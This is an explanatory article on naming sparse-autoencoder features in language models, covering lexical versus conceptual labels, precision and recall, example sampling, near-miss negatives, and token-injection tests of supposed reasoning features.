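# Choosing the right level of abstraction when naming features inside a neural network

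## What it means to name a feature and at which levels

Feature labelling means writing short descriptions of features, the units into which researchers break down a neural network's internal activity. Typical labels are "plural nouns", "errors in code" and "the Golden Gate Bridge". The practice is part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how networks produce their outputs by examining what happens inside them. People use the labels to monitor a model for certain behaviours, change what it does, or explain a particular answer.

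Several labels often seem to fit a single unit. For example, a unit that responds strongly to the word "forever" could be tracking that word or the idea of lasting without end, and a dozen example sentences may fit both labels equally well. Researchers usually describe choosing between such labels as picking a level of abstraction, a phrase that covers two separate decisions.

### From tokens to features

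A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. At each layer, every token has its own long list of numbers, called activations. One can treat this list as a vector in a space with one dimension for each number.

Naming a network's neurons one by one mostly fails, because a single neuron tends to respond to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the activation space and letting the directions overlap a little. This works as long as only a few features are present at once. Superposition is still a hypothesis, as Barez, Wu and colleagues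 (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and neurons with mixed responses can arise even in networks that have enough neurons to give each feature its own. But the hypothesis gave researchers a reason to name directions instead of neurons.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that searches for those directions. It has two halves. The encoder takes the activation vector $h$ of one token and computes a strength for every feature in its dictionary:

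$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature $i$ is silent when $z_i = 0$ and fires when $z_i$ is positive. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from those strengths:

$$\hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each column $w_i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ belongs to one feature. This is the feature's decoder direction, the vector that it contributes, scaled by $z_i$, whenever it is active. Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small, on average, over a large number of tokens:

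$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\,\|w_i\|$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes activity and so pushes most of the strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this version on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Their three dictionaries had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 fired on an average token. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained by any feature. Dictionary size also affects labelling, because one feature in a small dictionary can split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary.

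That training objective does not refer to meaning. The SAE gives each feature a direction and a number on each token, and somebody who looks at the feature afterwards adds any words describing it.

### How labels get written

Another language model usually writes the feature's label. The common method dates from 2023, when OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. One runs the model over a large body of text, records how strongly the feature fires on each token, keeps the passages with the highest values, and asks a language model what they have in common. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, illustrate this step with three fragments: one about the writer's strongest childhood memories, one about a deep appreciation for the power of science, and one about the most rewarding aspects of a career. The language model labels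 them "Personal experiences or opinions". That is reasonable, but a label about intensifiers would also fit, since the fragments contain "strongest", "deep" and "most rewarding". Feldhus and Kopf also note that language models often write labels that are too broad or generic.

A new label is a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They count a label based only on selected activating examples as weak evidence.

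Some features may not deserve a label at all. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected 200 randomly chosen features from one large dictionary by hand. For 155 of them, the texts that activated the feature most strongly showed no coherent pattern. Of the remaining 45, 23 had an accurate label on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their automatic labels. The experts in *DECODE* (2026) rated labels more favorably, finding 45 to 51% of features well explained, though noisy activation was the most common failure there too. The results probably differ largely because the studies used different dictionaries and standards. Asking which level of abstraction is right only makes sense for a feature that has some pattern to name.

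### Level and breadth

Labels come in three kinds. A lexical label names particular words or strings of characters. A syntactic label names a grammatical pattern or a position in the text. A conceptual label names a meaning that people can word in many ways. Feldhus and Kopf describe a similar range, from words starting with "anti-" to direct objects to categories such as capital cities and legal terminology.

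Lexical, grammatical and conceptual features should respond differently when the text changes. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, a lexical feature may stop firing when another word is substituted, but a grammatical feature should keep firing on its construction when the vocabulary changes. By the same logic, a conceptual feature should keep firing when the text is completely reworded. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet does fairly well on this test. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, with any English in brackets removed. This feature had the highest average activation in every language. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, even though the SAE was trained only on text.

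A label's breadth is the number of inputs that fit it. A label at any level can be broad or narrow.

| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | the word "forever" | tokens ending in "u" |
| Syntactic | a digit just before a closing bracket | plural nouns |
| Conceptual | the Golden Gate Bridge | monuments and popular tourist attractions |

The label "tokens ending in u" covers "you", "menu" and "Peru", which end in the same letter but have unrelated meanings. The label "the Golden Gate Bridge" refers to a single object, but it is about as abstract as a label can be with respect to wording, because it covers any description of the bridge in any language.

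Broadening a label only adds inputs, but changing its level from a word to its meaning can add some and drop others. For example, changing a label from "the word 'forever'" to "expressions of endless duration" adds "for all eternity" and excludes the clothing chain Forever 21. The two changes are easy to confuse because a word's meaning usually covers more text than the word itself, so the conceptual label tends to be broader.

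Even specialists switch between levels without saying so. To illustrate interpreting a neuron, Barez and colleagues imagine one that is active whenever the text contains the word "blue" and that, when amplified, pushes the model's output towards blue-related concepts. They conclude that it corresponds to the concept of blue, although only the output evidence concerns a concept rather than a word. The three experts in *DECODE* had a related problem. Each diagnosed between 138 and 168 automatic labels, and they disagreed mainly over whether a label had missed a syntactic pattern or the context.

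### Labels that disagree

For their system, SAEVerbalizer, Meng and colleagues trained a language model to label a feature from its decoder direction alone. They compared its labels with Neuronpedia's, which are based on the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and then looked at those texts.

| What the strongest texts show | Label on Neuronpedia | Label from the decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
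| always "forever", in varied contexts | lasting, enduring, eternal states | forever |
| always "lively", of debates, music and places | energetic social activities and atmospheres | lively atmosphere |
| "gu" at the start of unrelated words | Gu followed by letters or syllables | gu- prefix |
| always "nasty", of people, infections and software | describing bad or unpleasant things | nasty |
| always "sometimes", on varied topics | introduces contingencies | sometimes |
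| mostly "mere" before a noun phrase | just a basic descriptor | mere followed by a qualifier |

In the "forever" case, the labels differ in both level and breadth, and the evidence favours the word but isn't conclusive. A feature for endless duration would produce the same list if "forever" happened to activate it most strongly, with "eternal" and "everlasting" further down where nobody looked. The shorter label, "forever", is also ambiguous because it could name either the word or the idea, which is the point in dispute. Labelling the feature "the word forever" would avoid that ambiguity.

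In the "lively" case, both labels are conceptual and differ mostly in breadth, and Meng and colleagues classify it as a semantic abstraction. A third label, "the word lively", fits the reported evidence better than either, because the strongest token is "lively" every time, as with "forever", and the phrase "a lively debate" doesn't describe an atmosphere.

The two labels for "gu-" are at nearly the same level, since both name a string, but they differ on position. Read literally, "Gu followed by letters" would include "regular" and "argument", whereas the feature fires on "guarana", "gucci" and "guillaume", which all start with "gu". The word "prefix" is also slightly misleading, because "gu" is not a meaningful part of those words in the way that "un-" is part of "unhappy". A label can also combine levels, as the "mere" label does by naming both a word and its grammatical position.

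These are selected cases, and the automatic score in the same paper counts a broader or narrower version of a label as agreement, so neither shows how common such disputes are.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two mislabeled features. One was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The other was labeled "web development instructions" but responded to text about Dart, a programming language. The first label is at the wrong level, while the second is correctly conceptual but has the wrong breadth. In both cases, texts written to match the mistaken label failed to activate the feature.

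### Precision and recall

Two numbers make "too broad" and "too narrow" exact. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat a label as a way of predicting when a unit will be active, which gives:

- Recall: of the inputs on which the feature fires, the share that fit the label.
- Precision: of the inputs that fit the label, the share on which the feature fires.

Anthropic's papers use "specificity" for what we call recall here and "sensitivity" for what we call precision. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature labeled "Arabic script". Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired, so the label's recall was 81%. Recall ranged from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active. Precision was imperfect because the feature repeatedly failed to fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic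 definite article, where a second Arabic feature fired instead.

When a label is used to predict where a feature fires, its precision is harder to measure than its recall. Recall can be measured from the texts on which the feature fires, but precision requires a fair sample of everything that fits the label, which Templeton and colleagues say they struggled to get for abstract features.

Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 of the 1,000,000 tokens in a text, and two people propose labels for it. The numbers are invented, and we assume the feature either fires on a token or doesn't.

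| Label | Tokens that fit | Of those, tokens that fire | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word "forever" | 700 | 690 | 98.6% | 69% |
| expressions of endless duration | 2,500 | 950 | 38% | 95% |

When the lexical label predicts firing, it is almost always right, but it misses 310 of the 1,000 firings. The conceptual label misses only 50, but it also predicts firing on 1,550 tokens where the feature does not fire. The feature can't be a pure word detector, because at most 690 of the 950 firings that express endless duration can be on "forever", and at least 260 must come from other wording. It doesn't respond to endless duration in general either, since it does not fire on most examples of it. Which label is better depends on how one weighs missed firings against false predictions of firing.

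### What a wrong label costs

For someone monitoring a model, a label at the wrong level of abstraction can lead to missed cases and false alarms. Suppose a monitor raises a flag whenever the invented feature fires, and the person running it trusts the label "expressions of endless duration". Of its 1,000 flags, 950 are correct, which looks excellent, but the monitor misses 1,550 of the 2,500 real cases. The label's low precision gives the monitor poor coverage, and someone who reads only the flags would not notice.

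In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a real example of this problem involving backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. A feature that seems to detect backtracking may be responding to the word "wait", in which case it also fires on a request to wait by the entrance. When they removed such cue words from the texts, two standard kinds of SAE found under 5% of the backtracking.

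Steering means setting a feature's strength by hand to change the model's output, and a wrong label leads to side effects. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in Python code. It ignored the same misspelling in English prose but also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so they decided that it represented a broad variety of errors in code, though they doubted that it covered every kind. When they forced the feature strongly negative, the model predicted the output that a buggy program would have given without its bug. An engineer who stopped at the natural first guess, "typos", and turned the feature down to make the model more relaxed about spelling would have changed nothing about prose and might have stopped the model from reporting broken code.

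A feature label at the wrong level makes an explanation of a model's answer misleading. If a feature only tracks a word, for example, the evidence doesn't support saying that the model used the idea of eternity. Labels that are too broad make explanations vague. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two small models and found only 235 different labels. The experts had labelled 101 of the features "plural nouns". Many of these are in different layers, so the label may be true of all of them, but a reader of an explanation that cites "the plural nouns feature" can't tell which of the 101 features is meant.

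## Choosing the texts a label is based on

A label can only describe a pattern that appears in the texts the labeller saw, so the choice of texts strongly affects how abstract the label is. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, compared several ways of choosing these texts. Its sample prompt contains three highlighted phrases: "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "more than meets the eye". The only word they share is "the", so "idioms" is the obvious label. If all three highlights had been "over the moon", a labeller would probably have named that phrase instead, even if the feature was the same.

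Labellers draw on four main sources of text, which expose different mistakes.

| Texts | What they are good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | finding the feature's clearest pattern | leave out weaker firings on other wording |
| Samples from the whole activation range | catching labels that are too narrow | include noise, and can't expose a label that is too broad |
| Random texts where the feature is silent | catching labels that are wildly too broad | rarely resemble anything the label covers |
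| Near-miss negatives | catching labels that are slightly too broad or at the wrong level | don't show how common the mistake is in ordinary text |

### Why identical examples favour a narrow label

Labelling usually starts from the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and these often look alike. The invented feature described earlier fires on 1,000 of a million tokens. Of those million, 700 are the word "forever" and 2,500 express endless duration. If a labeller sees five examples, and each is "forever" used to mean endless duration, all five fit both "the word 'forever'" and "endless duration", but the first label feels safer.

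Research on how people learn words offers an explanation, called the size principle, which Tenenbaum and Griffiths set out in *Generalization, Similarity, and Bayesian Inference* (2001). Suppose that examples come at random from the $|h|$ things that a hypothesis $h$ covers. Each of those things then has a probability of $1/|h|$ of turning up on any one draw, so for $n$ examples that all fit the hypothesis:

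$$P(\text{examples} \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

If even one example doesn't fit a hypothesis, the examples have zero probability under it. A narrow hypothesis makes each matching example more probable than a broad one does, and this advantage multiplies with every further example. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), Xu and Tenenbaum found that adults and young children behave roughly this way. They often extended a new word to other dogs after hearing it for one Dalmatian, but mostly limited it to Dalmatians after hearing it for three.

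For the five examples of "forever", the likelihood ratio between the word and the concept is:

$$\frac{(1/700)^5}{(1/2500)^5} = \left(\frac{2500}{700}\right)^5 \approx 580$$

Someone who started out thinking the concept was ten times as likely as the word would end up favouring the word by 58 to 1. Labellers don't normally do this calculation, but it helps explain why a column of identical examples is so persuasive.

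The calculation assumes that the texts were drawn at random, but the list contains only the strongest activations. If "forever" happens to be the strongest trigger of a feature for endless duration, both hypotheses predict the same list, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. A labeller who treats the list as a random sample overstates the evidence that the feature represents the word by a factor of about 580.

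People learning a new word can take into account how the examples were chosen. In *Sensitivity to Sampling in Bayesian Word Learning* (2007), Xu and Tenenbaum found that adults and children generalized a word narrowly when a teacher who knew its meaning had picked the examples, but not when the learners had picked them themselves. Labellers likewise need to consider how their texts were chosen when they work from a list sorted by how strongly each text activates the feature.

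Five random firings would be better evidence, but still not enough. In the running example, 690 of the 1,000 firings are on "forever", so five random firings would all be on "forever" about 16% of the time. With twenty, the chance that all are on "forever" falls below 0.1%. The likelihood ratio also compares only the hypotheses someone has proposed, and here neither is quite right.

### Sampling the whole activation range

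EleutherAI tested whether wider sampling helps by having Llama-3 70B label features from SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Llama models. Some labels were based on the 10, 20 or 40 texts that activated the feature most strongly, others on random samples of the same sizes from all the texts that activated it, and some on a mixture. A language model then tried to identify activating texts using only the label. For GPT-2, labels based only on the strongest examples did worse because they were too narrow to cover weaker activations.

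Some of that advantage comes from the design of the test. The test texts came from every tenth of the activation range, and EleutherAI notes that labels should score higher when they are based on texts from the same distribution as the test. This is still the right test for anyone who will rely on the label whenever the feature fires. Someone who acts only when the feature fires strongly could reasonably accept a narrower label.

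EleutherAI found that weak firings also tend to be less related to what the feature seems to represent, especially in smaller dictionaries. The same was true of the "Arabic script" feature. A labeller who gave every firing equal weight might broaden that label to cover text unrelated to the feature's main pattern.

A sensible default is to mix the strongest examples with weaker ones. The procedure in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes up to ten of the strongest examples, plus five from each quarter of the range of nonzero activations. It also tests labels on a separate set of articles, so a label doesn't score well for describing a quirk of the texts it was based on. A labeller can find the main pattern in the strongest texts, then check whether it holds in the weaker ones. If it doesn't, the labeller can include the difference in the label, as in "the word 'forever',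 with weaker firings on other expressions of endless duration".

Choosing better examples seems to matter more than adding material to each one. When EleutherAI gave the labelling model extra information, such as activation values, or let it reason step by step, scores did not improve significantly and the labels tended to become vague.

### The same unit in different corpora

Even a perfect sample of a feature's firings covers only the corpus it came from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues described this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They took four datasets, including Wikipedia and a collection of books, and collected from each the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. A neuron could appear to encode a single simple concept in one dataset and something else in another. The illusion also affected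 combinations of neurons, which matters here because a feature's direction is such a combination.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English, and partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. Similar sentences lie close together in that space, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another, whether or not the direction represents what they share.

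SAE features should be less prone to this than neurons, since researchers train SAEs to separate unrelated patterns. But an SAE can't make up for missing texts. In a corpus of jewellery advertisements, a feature for endless duration would look like a feature for romantic promises. The easiest precaution is to check the label on more than one dataset, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended.

### Texts where the feature stays silent

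Texts that activate a feature can show that its label is too narrow, but not that it is too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word 'stop'" fits all of these activations. To discover that it is too broad, someone has to check a text such as "the next bus stop", which contains the word but doesn't activate the feature.

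Random silent texts are the easiest to collect, but they are a weak test of a label, and the test gets weaker as the feature gets rarer. In the running example, the feature is silent on 999,000 tokens, and the label "expressions of endless duration" wrongly predicts firing on 1,550 of them. The label is therefore correct on about 99.8% of the silent tokens, which looks almost perfect even though its precision is low.

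Texts from a contrasting category can be nearly as uninformative, because they differ from the activating texts in many ways. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues tested features selected by contrasting reasoning text with non-reasoning text. They found that 45 to 90% of these features fired after inserting a few associated tokens into non-reasoning text.

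A near-miss negative is a text that resembles those that activate a feature but does not activate it. Near misses test where the boundary of a label should lie. If the feature does not activate on "for all eternity", that is evidence against the label "expressions of endless duration", and if it does not activate on "Forever 21", that is evidence against the label "the word 'forever'".

One way to find texts that resemble a feature's activating texts but don't activate it is to look at neighbouring features. Two features with similar decoder directions often fire on similar texts, so a text that activates only the neighbour is a good candidate. EleutherAI tried this in 2024 but left the results in an appendix because its method did not fully account for features that fire together. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* addresses this by keeping only texts where the neighbour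 fires and the feature itself is inactive. It uses up to 50 of these texts per feature, alongside 50 random inactive texts. A label that does well on the random texts but badly on the neighbour's texts probably describes something the neighbouring features share.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to ignore unrelated patterns within one feature. To address the breadth, they use a similarity-based search to find close negative sentences, then try to falsify the label with them. They also replace the single free-form description with a structured one that has separate components, and refine it over repeated rounds with a tree-based method. Both changes improved the quality of the explanations, and the close negatives exposed biases in existing labelling methods.

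Dividing a description into components should make it easier to revise. Suppose a description of the "stop" feature has one component for the word and another for the negation before it. If "please stop" fails to activate the feature, the reviser can keep the component for the word and knows that the negation is essential. With a single phrase such as "requests and refusals to stop", it is much less clear what to change.

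Researchers can also write near misses by hand. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studies a feature that fires when a token that was followed by "board" earlier in the text appears again. This is a case of induction, which means continuing a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier. Tests on random repeated text ruled out the broader label "induction", because the feature fired only where the copied token was "board". To test the label "'board' comes next", the researchers wrote sentences in which the model confidently predicts "board" without having anything to copy, including one about fingernails on a chalkboard that breaks off after "chalk". The feature did not fire on these sentences, but it did when the researchers changed them to include induction.

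Near misses help in choosing between labels, but they give a poor estimate of a label's precision. In the running example, the label "the word 'forever'" covers 700 tokens, and the feature fires on all but ten. The label's precision is therefore about 99%, but a test set of only those ten tokens would put it at zero.

### Features that need several labels

Sometimes no single label fits because the texts contain several unrelated patterns. A labeller who insists on one label may then broaden it until it covers them all, such as "descriptive language".

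PRISM, the system in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), gives each unit five labels instead. It collects 1,000 passages from the top 1% by the unit's average activation and groups them into five clusters by similarity of content. A language model then labels each cluster from its 20 strongest passages. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had earlier called possibly monosemantic (having a single meaning), received labels about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. These labels are at different levels of abstraction, since the one about articles is syntactic and the one about experiences is conceptual.

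PRISM scores a label by using a language model to write texts that fit it, then comparing the unit's activations on those texts with its activations on control texts. The score, AUC, is the probability that a text written for the label activates the unit more than a control text does, so 0.5 is chance.

| Units | Best of five labels | Average of the five | Single label from another method |
|---|---|---|---|
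| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features (Gemma 2) | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The gain for neurons is smaller than it looks, because choosing the best of five labels after scoring them raises the score by itself. When PRISM's developers gave GPT-2 XL neurons other neurons' labels, the best of five still scored 0.65, about the same as the single label from the other method. The fairer comparison is between that 0.65 and PRISM's 0.85. For SAE features, extra labels brought no gain.

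That may be partly because SAE features have fewer unrelated patterns to separate. PRISM's choice of texts probably matters too. It ranks passages of 512 tokens by average activation, which suits a unit that responds to a topic throughout a passage. A feature that fires on one word barely changes the average. Grouping passages by content also makes topic labels more likely. A feature for the word "forever" could produce one cluster of wedding speeches and another of complaints about slow software, although a single label naming the word would cover both.

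One label at a different level of abstraction may cover all the clusters, which is worth checking before accepting several labels. PRISM roughly checks this by measuring how similar a unit's five labels are. For one unit, it gave nearly every cluster a label about units of time, so a single label would do.

### Language models that write their own tests

All of these methods rely on texts that already exist or that a person writes. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes new texts based on what it has already learned. GPT-5 first reads the ten texts that most strongly activate a feature and proposes four competing hypotheses, at least one of which concerns what should not activate it. It writes a test text for each hypothesis, and the system measures how strongly the text activates the feature. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or keeps it and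 tries a different text. Finally, it combines the accepted hypotheses into a label, which can have several parts.

One feature in the Qwen3-4b model had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'" on Neuronpedia. Han and colleagues found that "won't" and "don't" didn't activate it, so they narrowed the label to "can't". Another feature, in Gemma 2 2B, activated on locks in program code. Tests confirmed that it responded to several constructs with different names, including "RLock" in Python and "mutex" in C++, but not to a sentence about turning the lock on a door. That result supported the conceptual label, because it showed that the word "lock" wasn't enough to activate the feature.

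Another Qwen3-4b feature ended up with two lexical labels, the common noun "amnesty" and a small group of words ("Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong"). The feature did not activate on "hamster" or "Amsterdam", so "words containing 'mst'" would be too broad a label for that group.

The main experiment covered three models, four layers per model and ten features per layer. Han and colleagues had a language model write sentences from each label and counted how many pushed the feature above half of its highest activation in the original ten texts. Averaged over the twelve layers, 59% of the sentences written from SAGE's labels succeeded, compared with 30% for Neuronpedia's, and SAGE scored higher in every layer. SAGE's labels also predicted activations on unseen texts better, but by much less. Their average correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.64 for Neuronpedia's, and the two tied in one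 layer.

The larger gain is on a measure that favours narrow labels. A label that names only the strongest trigger can score perfectly, because every sentence containing that word will pass, even if the label leaves out many weaker firings. EleutherAI pointed out the same weakness in tests of this kind. Sentences written for the "stop" feature, for example, might all contain "don't", so the test would not show that the feature also fires after "won't".

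SAGE also starts from the ten strongest texts, so it is better at narrowing a broad label than at finding wording those texts don't suggest. If all ten contained "forever", GPT-5 would have to think of testing "for all eternity" on its own, and it could easily mistake a weak response to that phrase for a failed hypothesis. Also giving it some texts that activate the feature more weakly at the start would reduce that risk.

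## Testing whether a feature responds to words or to meaning

To find out whether a feature follows a word or an idea, a labeller can change the wording of a text while keeping its meaning, or keep the wording while changing the meaning. The two labels for the "forever" feature predict different results for most of the following texts:

| Text | "the word 'forever'" | "expressions of endless duration" |
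|---|---|---|
| "I'll love you forever" | fires | fires |
| "I bought it at Forever 21" | fires | silent |
| "I'll love you until the end of time" | silent | fires |
| "Je t'aimerai pour toujours" | silent | fires |

The first text contains both the word and the idea, so it can't show which one the feature responds to. Most ordinary text is like this, so labellers usually have to write the other kinds themselves. Before they do, they can get a rough answer from activations they have already recorded.

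### Counting the tokens that activate a feature

Token concentration is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on a few favourite tokens. Ma and colleagues use the 30 tokens with the highest average activation. If $V_{30}$ is that set, $v_n$ is the token at position $n$ and $z_{n,i}$ is the strength of feature $i$ there, then:

$$C_i = \frac{\sum_{n:\,v_n \in V_{30}} z_{n,i}}{\sum_n z_{n,i}}$$

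Ma and colleagues treat any value above 0.5 as high dependence on particular tokens. Between 30% and 78% of the features they tested as possible signs of reasoning exceeded 0.5, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

Token entropy measures how widely a feature's firings spread over the vocabulary, without fixing a number of favourites in advance. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, count how often feature $i$ fires on each token $v$, written $c_i(v)$, and turn the counts into shares:

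$$\pi_i(v) = \frac{c_i(v)}{\sum_{v'} c_i(v')} \qquad\qquad H_i = -\sum_v \pi_i(v)\,\log \pi_i(v)$$

With natural logarithms, $e^{H_i}$ is the effective number of tokens, the number that would give the same entropy if the feature fired on each equally often. Here are three invented features, including the "forever" feature. We assume its 310 firings on other wording are spread evenly over 31 tokens.

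| Feature | Entropy | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| fires equally on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" | 1.10 | 3 |
| fires on "forever" 69% of the time | 1.68 | 5.4 |
| fires equally on 50 tokens ending in "u" | 3.91 | 50 |

The feature that only detects a letter has the highest entropy, and the one that might represent a famous bridge has the lowest. Low entropy is a good reason to suspect a lexical feature, but high entropy is weak evidence of a conceptual one. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same ambiguity in real features. Among features that activated on fairly diverse tokens, some responded to ideas that people express in many ways, and others responded to short word fragments.

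Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, calculate the entropy of a feature's tokens, weighting each token by how strongly it activates the feature, but warn that this entropy does not directly measure abstractness. In one control, for example, they replaced the model's input with random noise, using a new random vector each time a token appeared, so no token had a stable identity. Entropy was consistently high, even though the input had no meaning for the features to track.

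Entropy also varies with depth. Heap and colleagues found that it rose through the layers of trained Pythia models, whereas Ma and colleagues found that it peaked in the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B. It's therefore safer to compare a feature's entropy only with that of other features in the same layer.

Another quick test is to run a token through the model by itself. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) does this for every token in the vocabulary and counts the features that fire strongly. A strong response shows that the feature doesn't need context. The test is most useful for ambiguous words such as "lock", where a feature for one sense should need some context.

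### Inserting a feature's favourite words

The injection test puts a feature's favourite words into unrelated text to see whether they are enough to activate it. Ma and colleagues used it on features that seemed to detect reasoning, because such features may only be following words like "wait", "but" and "let". They required a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

- Reasoning specificity: it activates reliably on reasoning and much less on other text.
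- Non-spurious correlation: it doesn't activate on other text just because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore".
- Semantic invariance: its activation stays about the same when someone rewrites the reasoning without changing the logic.

Ma and colleagues took 1,000 texts from each of two reasoning datasets and 1,000 from a general collection, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then compared reasoning with other text using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages in units of their pooled standard deviation:

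$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

The 100 features with the highest $d$ became candidates. Their average $d$ ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across the main experiments, so even these features' activations on the two kinds of text overlapped considerably.

Next, Ma and colleagues inserted each candidate's favourite words into the general texts in eight ways. Some methods added three single tokens, for example at the start, scattered through the text or in place of random words. Others added two-word or three-word sequences, or included the words that usually come before the favourites. The researchers then used Cohen's $d$ to compare texts with and without the insertions, and classified each feature by the method with the largest effect. The two highest classes also required $p < 0.01$, and the third $p < 0.05$.

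| Largest effect of inserting words | Class | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| $d \geq 0.8$ | token-driven | 44% |
| $0.5 \leq d < 0.8$ | partially token-driven | 12% |
| $0.2 \leq d < 0.5$ | weakly token-driven | 18% |
| $d < 0.2$, or not significant | context-dependent | 26% |

The shares cover 1,400 candidates from the 14 main configurations, each a combination of model, layer and dataset. A feature selected on both datasets counts twice. Eight other configurations used different models or different ways of ranking candidates, for a total of 22.

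The headline result, that a few inserted tokens activate 45 to 90% of candidates, comes from the 14 main configurations and includes small effects. Adding the other eight configurations widens the range to 43 to 96%. Counting only large effects, the range is 23 to 66% in the main configurations and 1 to 2% in Gemma 2 2B. A small effect is a slight rise in average activation, which is much weaker evidence for a lexical label than a feature firing at full strength on the word alone.

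In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, inserting words raised the candidate features' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to their mean of 558 on real reasoning. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning. The words accounted for much of the response, but probably not all of it.

The injection test also depends on inserting the word without the concept. "Therefore" can appear in a text that contains no reasoning, so a feature that responds to reasoning shouldn't fire on it. But a recipe with "the Eiffel Tower" inserted does mention the tower, so a conceptual feature for the tower should fire. For names of things, it's better to insert the same word in another sense, as with "Forever 21".

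### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues then tested up to 20 of the context-dependent features in each configuration. They gave Gemini 3 Pro each feature's favourite tokens and some strongly activating texts, and asked it to guess what the feature detected. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- text without reasoning that contained the suspected pattern, which counted if it pushed the feature above half of its highest activation on the reasoning texts
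- paraphrases of strongly activating reasoning, which counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that highest activation

Gemini wrote five of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and could stop early once three of each had succeeded. None of the 248 features from the main configurations or the 126 from the others qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

Some of the counterexamples are convincing. One feature fired on "First, I need to remove the core of the apple", and Gemini concluded that it detected the phrase "First, I need to". Another fired when a writer planned how to assemble a bookshelf, but not on a paraphrase that worked out how to divide 17 candies between two children without using phrases like "I need to".

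Others are easier to dispute. In one supposedly non-reasoning text, the writer works out which car tyre looks low and what to do about it, which is a simple kind of reasoning. Some paraphrases also lose the reasoning they were meant to keep. In one original, the writer describes first considering the state of AI research in order to answer a question. The paraphrase just states that generative AI is advancing rapidly, so a feature for deliberation should not activate on it.

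### Whether the criteria are too strict

A concept and its usual wording often occur together, so a feature that represents the concept could reasonably respond to the wording too. The word "therefore", for example, is evidence of reasoning, though sometimes misleading. Ma and colleagues describe their definition as intentionally strict and don't treat wording and reasoning as opposites. They also prove, in a simplified model, that sparsity favours a stable cue over the varied content that accompanies it.

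The bigger problem is that a few counterexamples show that a feature is imperfect, but not how imperfect. The "Arabic script" feature would fail a test like this too, because it repeatedly failed to fire on the prefix "al-", yet its label is still useful. Precision and recall on ordinary text would better show how often a reasoning label is wrong.

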